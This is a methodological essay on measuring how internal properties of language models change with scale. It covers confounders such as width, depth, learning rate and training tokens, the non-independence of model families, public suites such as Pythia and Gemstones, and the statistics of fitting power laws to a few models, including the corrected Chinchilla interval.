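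For example, suppose a vision model and a language model share nothing except 14 broad categories of about equal size, and order the items within each category independently. Each of the 1,024 items then has about 72 others in its category. An item's ten neighbours in each model are a random draw from these 72, so the expected agreement is 10/72, or 0.14. This is close to the 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues measured, and such a pair would easily pass the permutation test. Agreement would also stay stable at k = n/100, because the categories grow in proportion to the number of neighbours.

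This hypothesis can be tested with the larger gallery but not with the permutation test. If the models shared only 14 categories, each would contain more than a million of the 15 million items, and agreement at k = 10 would be about 0.00001. The measured value of 0.008 is hundreds of times higher, so the models must share more than 14 categories. Some of the excess comes from near-duplicate images that the clean-up missed, which make up most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues illustrate. But the slope of −0.57 that Shi and colleagues found also points to some finer shared structure, because agreement on a few fixed categories alone would fall with a slope of about −1.

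## Separating size from what changes with it

Controls that use random weights or shuffled captions can show that a pattern is real, but not that size causes it, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in shape, training settings and sometimes data. Any of these differences could produce a trend, or cancel one that size would otherwise produce.

### What developers change along with size

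```
developer ─────> data mix, tokenizer, attention type ──┐
    │                                                  │
    v        ┌─> width, depth, number of heads ────────┼─> trained network ─┐
target size ─┼─> learning rate, tokens seen ───────────┘                    ├─> observable
             └─> prompts, dictionary size ─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The arrows run from causes to effects. Some routes from size to the observable bypass the network, for example when a researcher uses a larger autoencoder dictionary for a larger model. The arrow from developer to target size matters when a study combines model families. If one developer supplies most of the small models and another most of the large ones, a difference between the developers' data will look like an effect of size.

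Two public suites of models show how much changes along with size, even under one developer. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of one design on the same text in the same order. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 14 smaller sizes on each of 25 text collections.

| What changes | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | DataDecide, 4 million to 1 billion | How it could create or hide a trend |
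|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 to 5,120 | 64 to 2,048 | Probes on wider models have more weights to fit |
| Depth | 6 to 36 layers | 8 to 16 layers | The same layer number lies relatively earlier in a deeper model |
| Heads per layer | 8 to 40 | 8 to 16 | The best of many heads scores higher than the best of a few |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.00012 | 0.014 to 0.0021 | Smaller steps may leave the weights in a different state |
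| Tokens seen | 300 billion | 0.4 to 100 billion | Larger models may be further along in training |
| Tokens per parameter | 4,300 to 25 | About 100 | Small models may have stopped improving long before the end |
| Data mix and tokenizer | Fixed | Fixed within each collection | Between families, the same word may be rarer or split into more tokens |

Suppose an observable O depends on the parameter count N and on another quantity z, such as the learning rate, as O ∝ N^β·z^γ, and that developers set z ∝ N^δ. A log-log plot of O against N then has the slope

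β + γ·δ.

In both suites, the learning rate falls with model size, with an exponent δ of about −0.33. If an observable doesn't depend directly on size but grows with the square root of the learning rate (β = 0, γ = 0.5), its measured slope against size is about −0.17 in both. If it also grows directly with size at β = 0.17, it looks constant in both. Agreement between the two suites is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because their developers scaled the learning rate in much the same way.

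Models of different sizes can be trained on the same number of tokens D or the same ratio of tokens to parameters N, but not both. Pythia fixes D, so tokens per parameter fall as models grow, while DataDecide fixes the ratio, so D rises with N. If an observable O is proportional to N^a·D^b, the slope of log O against log N is a in Pythia and a + b in DataDecide. If b = −a and a is nonzero, O changes with model size in Pythia but stays constant in DataDecide.

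In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia sizes with nine new seeds each. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark performance dropped at every size except the largest (410 million parameters). Comparing final checkpoints across these sizes therefore partly measures the smaller models' late decline.

### The choice of size axis

A transformer has about κ·depth·width² non-embedding parameters. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this formula to study how to divide parameters between width and depth. In Pythia, κ is almost exactly 12. Models with very different shapes can have the same parameter count, and a quantity's slope against parameter count can differ between suites. The table gives log-log slopes against non-embedding parameters, calculated between the smallest and largest model in each set.

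| Observable proportional to | Slope in Pythia | Slope in DataDecide's four largest sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.28 | 0 |
| Width divided by depth | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Tokens seen | 0 | 0.92 |

DataDecide's four largest sizes all have 16 layers, so anything that depends only on depth is constant across them, even though the parameter count almost quadruples. In Pythia, the ratio of width to depth grows only 1.7-fold while parameters grow 600-fold. An observable that depends on this ratio could therefore appear conserved across Pythia but change in a model with an unusual ratio.

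McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, plotted the width and depth of industry models and of models from earlier scaling studies, and found that most lie near a single line. If width and depth both grow as N^(1/3) and an observable O ∝ width^a·depth^b, a plot of log O against log N has slope (a + b)/3 and can be used to estimate only the sum a + b. If the effects of width and depth are equal and opposite, the slope is zero and O looks conserved even though it depends on both.

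*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fits separate power laws in width, depth and data to the losses of the models used to derive the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. Those models had fairly similar proportions, so width and depth mostly increased together, and the fit can separate their effects only through small deviations from that pattern.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count embedding parameters. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters in total but only 19 million outside the embeddings. From the smallest to the largest model, the total grows 171-fold and the non-embedding count 599-fold, so switching to the non-embedding count shrinks an exponent by a fifth. Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses. McLeish and colleagues recount that later researchers traced most of the disagreement between two famous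 scaling laws for loss to this choice.

Training compute is roughly 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In Pythia, D is fixed, so an exponent against compute equals the exponent against parameters. In DataDecide, D grows in proportion to N, so the exponent against compute is half the exponent against parameters.

The best axis is the size variable that the proposed explanation relies on. For example, the overlap of random directions depends on width, so a claim about it belongs on a width axis. Anyone who knows a future model's width can then apply the claim without guessing the model's shape. Without an explanation, a researcher can plot the observable against each axis. If it is flat on only one, the researcher should state the claim in terms of that axis.

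### Attention type in Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* attributes a difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families to their attention design. Pythia uses standard attention, in which each head computes its own keys and values. Keys help determine which tokens a head attends to, and values are the information it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, and in the models tested, each group of six or seven heads shares one set of keys and values.

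The paper ablated (disabled) heads one at a time, in order of importance, and counted how many it took to reduce performance on a task by 80%. The three tasks were naming the recipient in a sentence, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), and factual recall (completing facts such as a country's capital).

| Ablations needed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
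|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | Over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts shared within the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The families don't overlap in any row, but the unit of counting may differ between them. Disabling a shared set of values disables every head that uses it, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 probably removes six or seven heads. The paper's ranking supports this reading. The top head for factual recall in all three Qwen2.5 models is the first in its group, as it would be if every head in a group had the same score.

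Counting heads reverses the order for naming the recipient, which takes six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5 could remove as many as 36 or 42 heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. The gap remains for shared facts, where Qwen2.5 needs six or seven heads and Pythia needs at least 50.

The factual recall rows also show that the choice of test items can create a trend. When each Pythia model is tested on the facts it knows, the head count falls from 135 to 4 as size increases. But larger models know more facts, including harder ones. On the 84 facts that all three models know, the count falls and then rises. The smallest model has only 144 heads, however, and as shares of each model's total, these counts decline steeply, from 94% to 13% to 9%.

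The paper reports an abrupt change within Qwen2.5, which it calls a phase transition. Disabling all attention in the first layer removes 36% of factual accuracy in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97% in the 1.5-billion one and 93% in the 7-billion one. But the paper has only one training run at each of these three sizes, and only one model is below the supposed threshold. A gradual change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, or an unusual seed, would give the same three numbers. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, which needs eight ablations according to the text and one according to the results table.

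In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for naming the recipient is also in the first layer. Disabling attention there may damage everything that follows, so a bottleneck in that layer is not necessarily a circuit for one task. The paper's control was to disable a random head in the middle layers, which did no harm. A better control would be to disable the same first-layer heads and measure performance on unrelated text.

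Even a clean difference in circuits between Pythia and Qwen2.5 wouldn't show that the type of attention caused it. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) lists other ways in which the two families differ. Pythia runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence. Qwen2.5 also has a different kind of MLP and normalisation, and a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens. The developers used different training data, and *Architecture, Not Scale* tested factual recall with sentence completions in Pythia but with questions in Qwen2.5.

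All these differences coincide exactly with attention type, so the six models provide only two data points about its effect. If the families differ for some other reason, the difference still has an even chance of going in the predicted direction. With three families of each type, chance alone would separate them perfectly in that direction one time in 20. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate architecture from training, and that a decisive experiment would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

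Two dissimilar families are much more useful for testing whether a result generalises. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* developed a score on Pythia that predicts which blocks suffer most from lower numerical precision. The score was also the best predictor at every size of Qwen2.5 tested. This agreement is more informative because the families differ in many ways, so the score's success can't depend on any feature specific to Pythia.

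### A broader comparison of behaviour

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares 1,418 checkpoints from about 80 training runs. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two text collections. They included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

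At each checkpoint, the models gave probabilities to words in ordinary sentences. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the logarithms of these probabilities: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. During training, every model first moved towards predicting common words, then relied more on the preceding words, and then changed more slowly.

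The phases occurred in the same order in every model, but their timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, while in Open-GPT2, a family with two sizes, the larger model entered them later. Someone who studied only one family could have reported a law relating size to timing, and its direction would have depended on which family they studied.

Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, called Parc, to isolate the effect of architecture. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV each had six seeds, and models with the same seed saw the same text at the same step. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. This removes data and tokenizer as explanations, but only for models with 130 to 169 million parameters trained on about 2 billion tokens.

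All these measurements concern behaviour, and models that predict the same words may compute them differently. A count of attention heads couldn't apply to Mamba, which has none. The study is a better example of how to vary architecture, data and size than of a conserved internal quantity.

### Models in a family are not independent

Models in one family share data, code and many training choices, so a peculiarity of the recipe can move all of them in the same direction. If n models come in families of m, and the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variation around the overall trend, then an average over the models is about as precise as one over

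n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent models. Thirty models in six families of five, with ρ = 0.8, are worth about seven.

Shared peculiarities can also give a pooled trend the wrong sign. Suppose an observable is 0.60 and 0.55 in one family's models with 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters, and 0.80 and 0.75 in another family's models with 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹. Within each family it falls by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in size, but a line through all four points rises by 0.07. In general,

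pooled slope = w·(within-family slope) + (1 − w)·(between-family slope),

where w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. Here w is 0.2 and the between-family slope is 0.10, so the pooled line mostly describes the difference between the developers.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found one in a measurement of network weights. For each weight matrix W, they took the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, fitted the tail of their distribution as λ^(−α), and averaged α over the layers. Their theory predicts that better networks have a lower α.

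One set of 54 image classifiers contained groups of networks that had the same depth and differed only in training settings. Within each group, networks with a lower α had higher test accuracy, as predicted. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, higher accuracy went with a higher α. The trend for a measure of weight size also reversed, in the opposite direction. Neither trend reversed in another set of 96 classifiers, although some trends within groups were weak. Pooling therefore does not always mislead, but a pooled plot alone cannot show whether it has.

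A within-family slope removes the effect of anything that is constant across the family, such as its tokenizer, but not of anything the developer changes with size, such as the learning rate.

### Comparing the average trend with its spread

A random-slopes model estimates an average trend and also how much families depart from it:

O_ij = (μ + u_j) + (β + v_j)·x_ij + ε_ij.

Here O_ij is the observable in model i of family j, and x_ij is the logarithm of the model's size. The average level and slope are μ and β. Family j departs from them by u_j and v_j, which the model treats as normally distributed around zero, and ε_ij is the remaining noise. If σ_v is the standard deviation of v_j, the reliability of the trend is

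R = β² / (β² + σ_v²).

R is near 1 when all families have almost the same slope, and 0.5 when the spread between families is as large as the average slope. When the claim is that an observable is constant, the average slope β is near zero, so R is also near zero however much the slopes vary between families. The useful number is then σ_v, the spread between families, because the average slope can be zero even when the observable rises in some families and falls in others.

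*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended version to benchmark scores from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, letting the slope vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor and type of further training. Many of these models were modified copies of a few base models, which makes ordinary regressions look more precise than they are.

The squared average slope was only 1.12 times the total variance of the slopes, so R was 0.53. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one combination in seven would get worse with size. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variance in slopes, contributors for 17% and architectures for 13%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that quoting the average scaling law alone would be misleading. When they instead estimated a general ability underlying all the benchmarks, its slope had a reliability of 0.97.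 This reliability and R come from different methods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the instability comes from the individual benchmarks.

More families make the estimate of β more precise, but they don't reduce σ_v, which limits predictions for a new family. Wu and Wei's exponents for probe error were −0.22 in Qwen2.5 and roughly −0.40 and −0.10 in two other families. If we treat these three families as a random sample, the average is −0.24, but the 95% prediction interval for another family runs from about −0.99 to 0.51, so even the sign of its exponent is uncertain. Using all five of Wu and Wei's families would probably narrow the interval.

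### Public suites for controlled comparisons

Several groups have released models that remove particular confounders.

| Suite | Models | Seeds | Checkpoints | What it rules out or measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 1 | 154 per model | Data, data order, batch size and total tokens |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million | 10 | 154 per run | The same, and it measures variation between seeds |
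| Gemstones | 22 shapes, 50 million to 2 billion | 1 | Over 4,000 in all | The link between width and depth |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion, on 25 text collections | 3 | Over 30,000 in all | Dependence on one data mix, and changes in tokens per parameter |
| Parc | 3 architectures, 130 to 169 million | 6 | 73 per run | Data, data order and tokenizer, when comparing architectures |

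Some pairs of Pythia models help separate the effects of width and depth. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, so they differ mainly in width. The 1B and 1.4B models both have a width of 2,048, but the first has 16 layers and the second has 24. The learning rate also differs within each pair, and the 1B and 1.4B models have different numbers of heads.

PolyPythias shows how much a result can depend on one seed. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in loss during training. Because 410 million is the largest size in the suite, including such a run would change the slope of any line fitted across the sizes. The new seeds change both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the suite can't separate their effects.

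van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven language tasks at many checkpoints. Probe scores rose with model size, but the speed at which the probes' directions changed followed a similar course at every size. The angle between successive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees. The same training runs therefore contain one internal observable that depends on size and another whose curve looks much the same across a 29-fold range.

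Gemstones allows the most direct test of the size axis, because its models with about 1 billion parameters include one with a width of 1,280 and 36 layers and another with a width of 2,560 and 8 layers. If an observable differs between these two by more than a change of random seed would explain, parameter count alone doesn't determine it. Parameter count alone doesn't determine benchmark accuracy, which rises with depth at roughly equal compute. McLeish and colleagues found that wide models had the advantage when they measured training time instead of the number of operations, but they attribute this partly to how they divided the work between processors.

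The suite also includes runs with half the learning rate and runs in which the learning rate declines to zero at the end. One of the laws fitted to these runs relates the best parameter count to compute. With one fitting method, its exponent was 0.46 on the main runs, 0.51 with half the learning rate and 0.60 with the final decline. Using only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens raised it to 0.80. A second fitting method was more stable, with exponents from 0.67 to 0.75. These laws describe loss, but an exponent for an internal observable could be just as sensitive to these choices.

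DataDecide lets researchers fit a separate slope for each of 25 text collections and so estimate σ_v for data alone. Ranking the collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two would give the better model at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Some of the errors come from noise between seeds, but others may reflect real differences in how performance grows with size. DataDecide has complete runs for all three seeds only at the largest size, because the extra runs of smaller models were stopped early.

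The suites with several seeds stop at 169 million, 410 million or 1 billion parameters, and only Pythia has models larger than 2 billion. Above 2 billion, researchers can't yet use these suites to tell a change in the trend from a difference between seeds.

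## Fitting a power law to a handful of models

Even a suite of models trained with the same data and recipe usually has only a few sizes, so a power law for an internal observable is often fitted to three to six points. In their shared-neuron study, Dravid and colleagues show how much such a fit can establish by reporting a power law, testing it against several controls and giving the counts behind one of their fits.

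### How the study matches neurons

Dravid and colleagues compare two models in four steps.

1. Run both models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text.
2. Cut the text wherever both models have a token boundary, and average each neuron's activation within each piece. This step lets them compare models that split text differently.
3. Compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
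4. Keep a pair of neurons if each is the other's closest match.

The measured quantity is the number of neuron pairs kept. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weak match counts as long as neither neuron has a better one. Each point on a curve comes from models of similar size in different families, such as Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, and the size axis shows their average neuron count.

The fitted exponents lie between about 0.5 and 0.7, with R² around 0.99. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of shared neurons by 1.4 to 1.6, so larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of their neurons. The language curves cover about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Vision models give exponents in the same range.

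| Language curve | Points | Smallest and largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | Pythia-160M and OPT-125M; Pythia-12B and OPT-13B |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B; OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | Pythia-1.4B and partners; Pythia-12B and partners |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | Pythia-160M and GPT2-124M; Pythia-1.4B and GPT2-1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | Pythia-160M and partners; Pythia-1.4B and partners |

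The five curves are not independent. Pythia and OPT each appear in four of them. The three-family curves count neurons with a match in both other families, so they reuse matches from the two-family curves.

### What the controls rule out

Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks with three seeds and found few matches and no steady trend with size. In a second control, they used trained networks but shuffled the text positions of one model, so each neuron kept its range of activations but no longer responded to the same text as its counterpart. This left 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady trend.

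These baselines had to be measured because a simple calculation gives a very different answer. If all the correlations between two models were independent random numbers, a given pair would be mutual nearest neighbours with probability 1/(N_A + N_B − 1), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of neurons. With N neurons in each model, about N/2 pairs would match by chance, so the exponent would be 1. The measured baselines are far lower, probably because neurons within a model resemble one another, which makes a few neurons the closest match for many others.

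A third control separates the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. Dravid and colleagues took two seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and counted the matches between the two seeds at seven points in training. The exponent was 0.14 before training, 1.11 after 2 billion tokens and 0.83 after 21 billion. It stayed at 0.68 or 0.69 from 52 billion tokens to the end. All sizes had been trained on the same number of tokens at each point, so a difference in training tokens can't explain the trend at these sizes.

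Models trained on the same number of tokens aren't necessarily equally far along in training, though. Pythia-12B finishes training with 25 tokens per parameter. The 410-million-parameter model reached that ratio after about 10 billion tokens, when its count was still changing. The count fell from 9,770 matches at 2 billion tokens to 3,787 at 21 billion, then rose to 5,154 at 52 billion, or almost 130 tokens per parameter. If tokens per parameter determine when the count settles, the counts for the largest Pythia models on the main curves may not have settled.

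### Refitting five counts

The final checkpoints of the third control give the following counts. The fitted line is an ordinary least-squares fit on log-log axes.

| Neurons | Matches | Fitted line | Deviation | Slope to the next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 529 | −2% | 0.59 |
| 6,144 | 778 | 850 | −8% | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 1,366 | +12% | 0.66 |
| 36,864 | 3,156 | 2,897 | +9% | 0.50 |
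| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5,667 | −9% | |

With x for the logarithm of the neuron count and y for the logarithm of the number of matches, the exponent is

a = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 5.263 / 7.692 = 0.684.

The squared deviations from the line add up to 0.0375. Fitting the line's slope and height uses two of the five degrees of freedom and leaves three, so the variance around the line is 0.0375/3, or 0.0125. The standard error of the slope is √(0.0125/7.692), or 0.040. With three degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from 0.56 to 0.81. The large-sample multiplier, 1.96, would give 0.61 to 0.76, which is too narrow.

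Even the wider interval assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the deviations are independent. The deviations don't look like counting noise, because four of the five are 8 to 12%, while the count at each size varies by about 5% at most between the last three checkpoints. But all the checkpoints at one size come from the same two training runs, so we can't tell from the table whether another pair of seeds would deviate in the same way.

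The middle sizes also lie above the line and both ends below it, which suggests a curve that flattens. With a squared term added to the fit, the slope falls from 0.86 at the smallest size to 0.51 at the largest. The squared term isn't significant (p = 0.29), but with two degrees of freedom left, only a very strong bend would reach significance.

The models' shape may explain the bend. The three smallest Pythia models all have six layers and differ in width, while the next two have 12 and 24 layers. The slope is 0.78 from the first size to the third and 0.58 from the third to the fifth. Widening a model may add more shared neurons than deepening it does. If so, no single exponent relating shared neurons to neuron count would apply to models of every shape.

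### Why R² stays near 0.99

The counts vary tenfold, so deviations of around 10% hardly lower R², which mainly shows that larger models have more matches.

R² does determine the precision of the slope, once we also know the number of points n:

standard error / slope = √[(1 − R²) / (R²·(n − 2))].

For an exponent of 0.6 and an R² of 0.99, the 95% intervals are:

| Points | Interval for the exponent |
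|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

A three-point curve with an R² of 0.99 is therefore compatible with both no growth and growth faster than the neuron count. Two of the five language curves have three points.

R² can also be high when the line clearly fits poorly. After 2 billion tokens, the five Pythia sizes had 254, 630, 417, 5,192 and 9,770 matches. The third model had fewer matches than the second, and the fitted line predicts about 1,000 for it, but R² is still 0.90.

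### Other curves through the same points

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, proposed three steps for checking a suspected power law: estimating its parameters, testing whether the data deviate from it more than a true power law would allow, and comparing it with rival forms. They warn that a least-squares fit, even when its estimates are accurate, doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. Their tests apply only to distributions, such as the sizes of cities, but the three steps apply equally well to a relation between two quantities, such as matches and neurons.

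For the third step, the table shows each form fitted to the logarithms of the five Pythia counts and extended to 2 million neurons. That is about 20 times the largest size in this experiment and roughly the largest size on the main language curves.

| Form | Fitted parameters | R² | Matches predicted at 2 million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, c·N^a | 2 | 0.990 | 44,500 |
| Power of the logarithm, c·(ln N)^γ | 2 | 0.994 | 25,400 |
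| Saturating, M·N/(N + K) | 2 | 0.992 | 7,200 |
| Broken power law, bend at 12,288 | 3 | 0.995 | 33,800 |
| Logarithmic, c·(ln N − b) | 2 | 0.92 | 6,800 |

Only the logarithmic form fails. It predicts 45% too many matches at the second size, and its deviations form a clear arc. The broken power law, the power of the logarithm, and the saturating curve, which levels off at about 7,300 matches, all fit slightly better than the power law. The broken power law is helped by an extra parameter and a bend placed after looking at the data, but the other two have neither advantage. The predictions of the four forms that fit differ by a factor of six.

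The main curves make an early ceiling unlikely, because the number of matches keeps rising up to about 2 million neurons. But those curves count matches between different model families, so they can't supply the missing points for matches between two Pythia seeds.

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compares the same two forms for how the entropy of blocks of text grows with their length. For one novel, a power law had an R² of 0.90 to 0.96, while a power of the logarithm had an R² above 0.97. Across natural texts, the two forms were hard to tell apart at the lengths available.

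Power-law fits can give very different predictions even when they share the same form. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied laws that model loss as a constant plus one or more power-law terms. On synthetic data, they found two sets of parameters that both came within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the two fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75. On four real sets of training runs, they compared fits at least as good as the one a standard procedure returned. The estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the procedure had missed the best fit. The researchers recommend reporting the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits, and their algorithm computes guaranteed bounds on that range.

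The constant term matters because it changes the exponent. If y = E + A·N^(−α), the slope on a log-log plot is

−α · A·N^(−α) / (E + A·N^(−α)),

which is always shallower than −α when E is positive. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving out the constant can understate exponents for the loss more than twofold. The same could happen with probe errors. If mislabelled examples kept the error of Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 probes from ever falling below 0.03, the exponent for the remaining error, calculated from the smallest and largest models, would be about −0.35 instead of −0.22.

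For shared neurons, the constant would be the number of chance matches. The untrained Pythia models had 51, 101, 143, 97 and 106 matches, in order of size. Subtracting these from the final counts raises the exponent from 0.68 to 0.72. This correction is rough, because chance matches may be rarer in trained networks, but it moves the exponent by almost one standard error.

With enough data, comparing how well different curves fit can be decisive. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both a power law and an exponential to the loss of small transformers. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when they varied the amount of data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller when they varied the number of parameters, which is a good reason to reject the exponential. For the shared-neuron counts, the power law has no such advantage over the other curves.

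A wider range of sizes would separate the curves better than more points in the same range. One rule of thumb is that the line should be straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. The five Pythia models span a factor of 32 in neurons and 10 in matches. With an exponent of 0.6, the models would have to span a factor of 2,000 in neurons to span a factor of 100 in matches.

### The Chinchilla interval

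The fitting procedure can introduce errors of its own, and the best-known example comes from the loss. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to more than 400 training runs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained. It implies that the best model size grows with compute as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

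In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, excluded five outliers and refitted the law. They estimated *a* at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. This implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the published one. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required some 600,000 training runs.

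One of the original paper's lead authors later explained the mistake. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early when the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of the data to estimate its uncertainty. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so every resample gave nearly the same answer.

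With the published parameters, the residuals (the differences between the measured and fitted values) weren't centred on zero, largely because the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded value, a plot of the residuals looked almost normal, but the fit was still significantly worse than the new one. So a residual plot can help reveal a bad fit, but a plot that looks normal isn't enough to show that the fit is good.

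Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, reproduced the correction to the interval with an automatic method for reading data from figures. The new fit recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, as did the two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this practical advice holds up when the original analysis is perturbed.

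Errors of this kind are hard to find when papers leave out the details of a fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 quantified a law but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and most did not meaningfully validate the law. The number of data points per law ranged from four to several hundred. Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of training runs, varying one choice at a time, and found that every choice affected the result. These choices included the form of the law, the range of models, how parameters were counted and the starting values.

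They also advise against fitting a straight line to logarithms by default, because taking logarithms gives more weight to errors in small values. For the Pythia counts, a log-log fit, which treats a 10% error as equally serious at every size, gives an exponent of 0.68. A fit to the raw counts, which treats an error of 100 matches as equally serious at every size, gives 0.61. The right choice depends on how the counts vary between training runs, which one pair of seeds per size can't show.

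### Intervals that include variation between training runs

Repeated training runs would supply the missing information. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of these five sizes, enough for five separate pairs per size, with no model used twice. With m sizes and r pairs at each, a researcher can compare

F = [S_line / (m − 2)] / [S_seeds / (m·(r − 1))],

where S_line is r times the sum of squared deviations of the size averages from the fitted line, and S_seeds is the sum of squared deviations of individual pairs from the average for their size. If the power law is correct, F should be near 1. This is the second of Clauset and colleagues' three steps, adapted to a relation between two quantities. If pairs at one size typically differ by 3%, deviations of around 10% from the line would mean that the power law is wrong in detail. If they differ by 10%, the line may be correct.

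The experiment wouldn't take much compute. Dravid and colleagues report that matching two models of around 100 million parameters takes about half an hour on eight graphics cards. But the experiment would give an interval only for Pythia models of these shapes. An interval for a new family also has to include the spread between families.

### Two-thirds or three-quarters

Biologists have argued for decades about the exponent relating an animal's resting metabolic rate to its mass, which is far easier to measure than an exponent fitted to a handful of models. In the 1880s, Max Rubner proposed that metabolic rate is proportional to surface area and therefore to mass^(2/3). In the 1930s, Max Kleiber found an exponent closer to 3/4. A later theory based on the branching of blood vessels also predicts 3/4.

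The two exponents differ by 1/12, so over a k-fold range of body mass the two laws' predictions diverge by a factor of only k^(1/12). That factor is 1.21 for a tenfold range and 2.8 between a 20-gram mouse and a 4-tonne elephant.

If n points lie evenly on a logarithmic scale over a k-fold range and scatter around the line with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, the number needed to tell apart two exponents that differ by Δ is about

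n = (2.8·σ/Δ)² / [(ln k)²/12].

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The table uses Δ = 1/12.

| Range of sizes | Ratio between the two laws | Points needed, σ = 0.3 | Points needed, σ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.21 | 230 | 31 |
| 32-fold | 1.33 | 101 | 14 |
| 100-fold | 1.47 | 58 | 8 |

The last column uses the scatter of the Pythia counts, and the 32-fold row uses their range. Distinguishing an exponent of 2/3 from one of 3/4 for shared neurons would take about 14 independent points, almost three times as many as the study has. Both exponents lie well inside the interval of 0.56 to 0.81.

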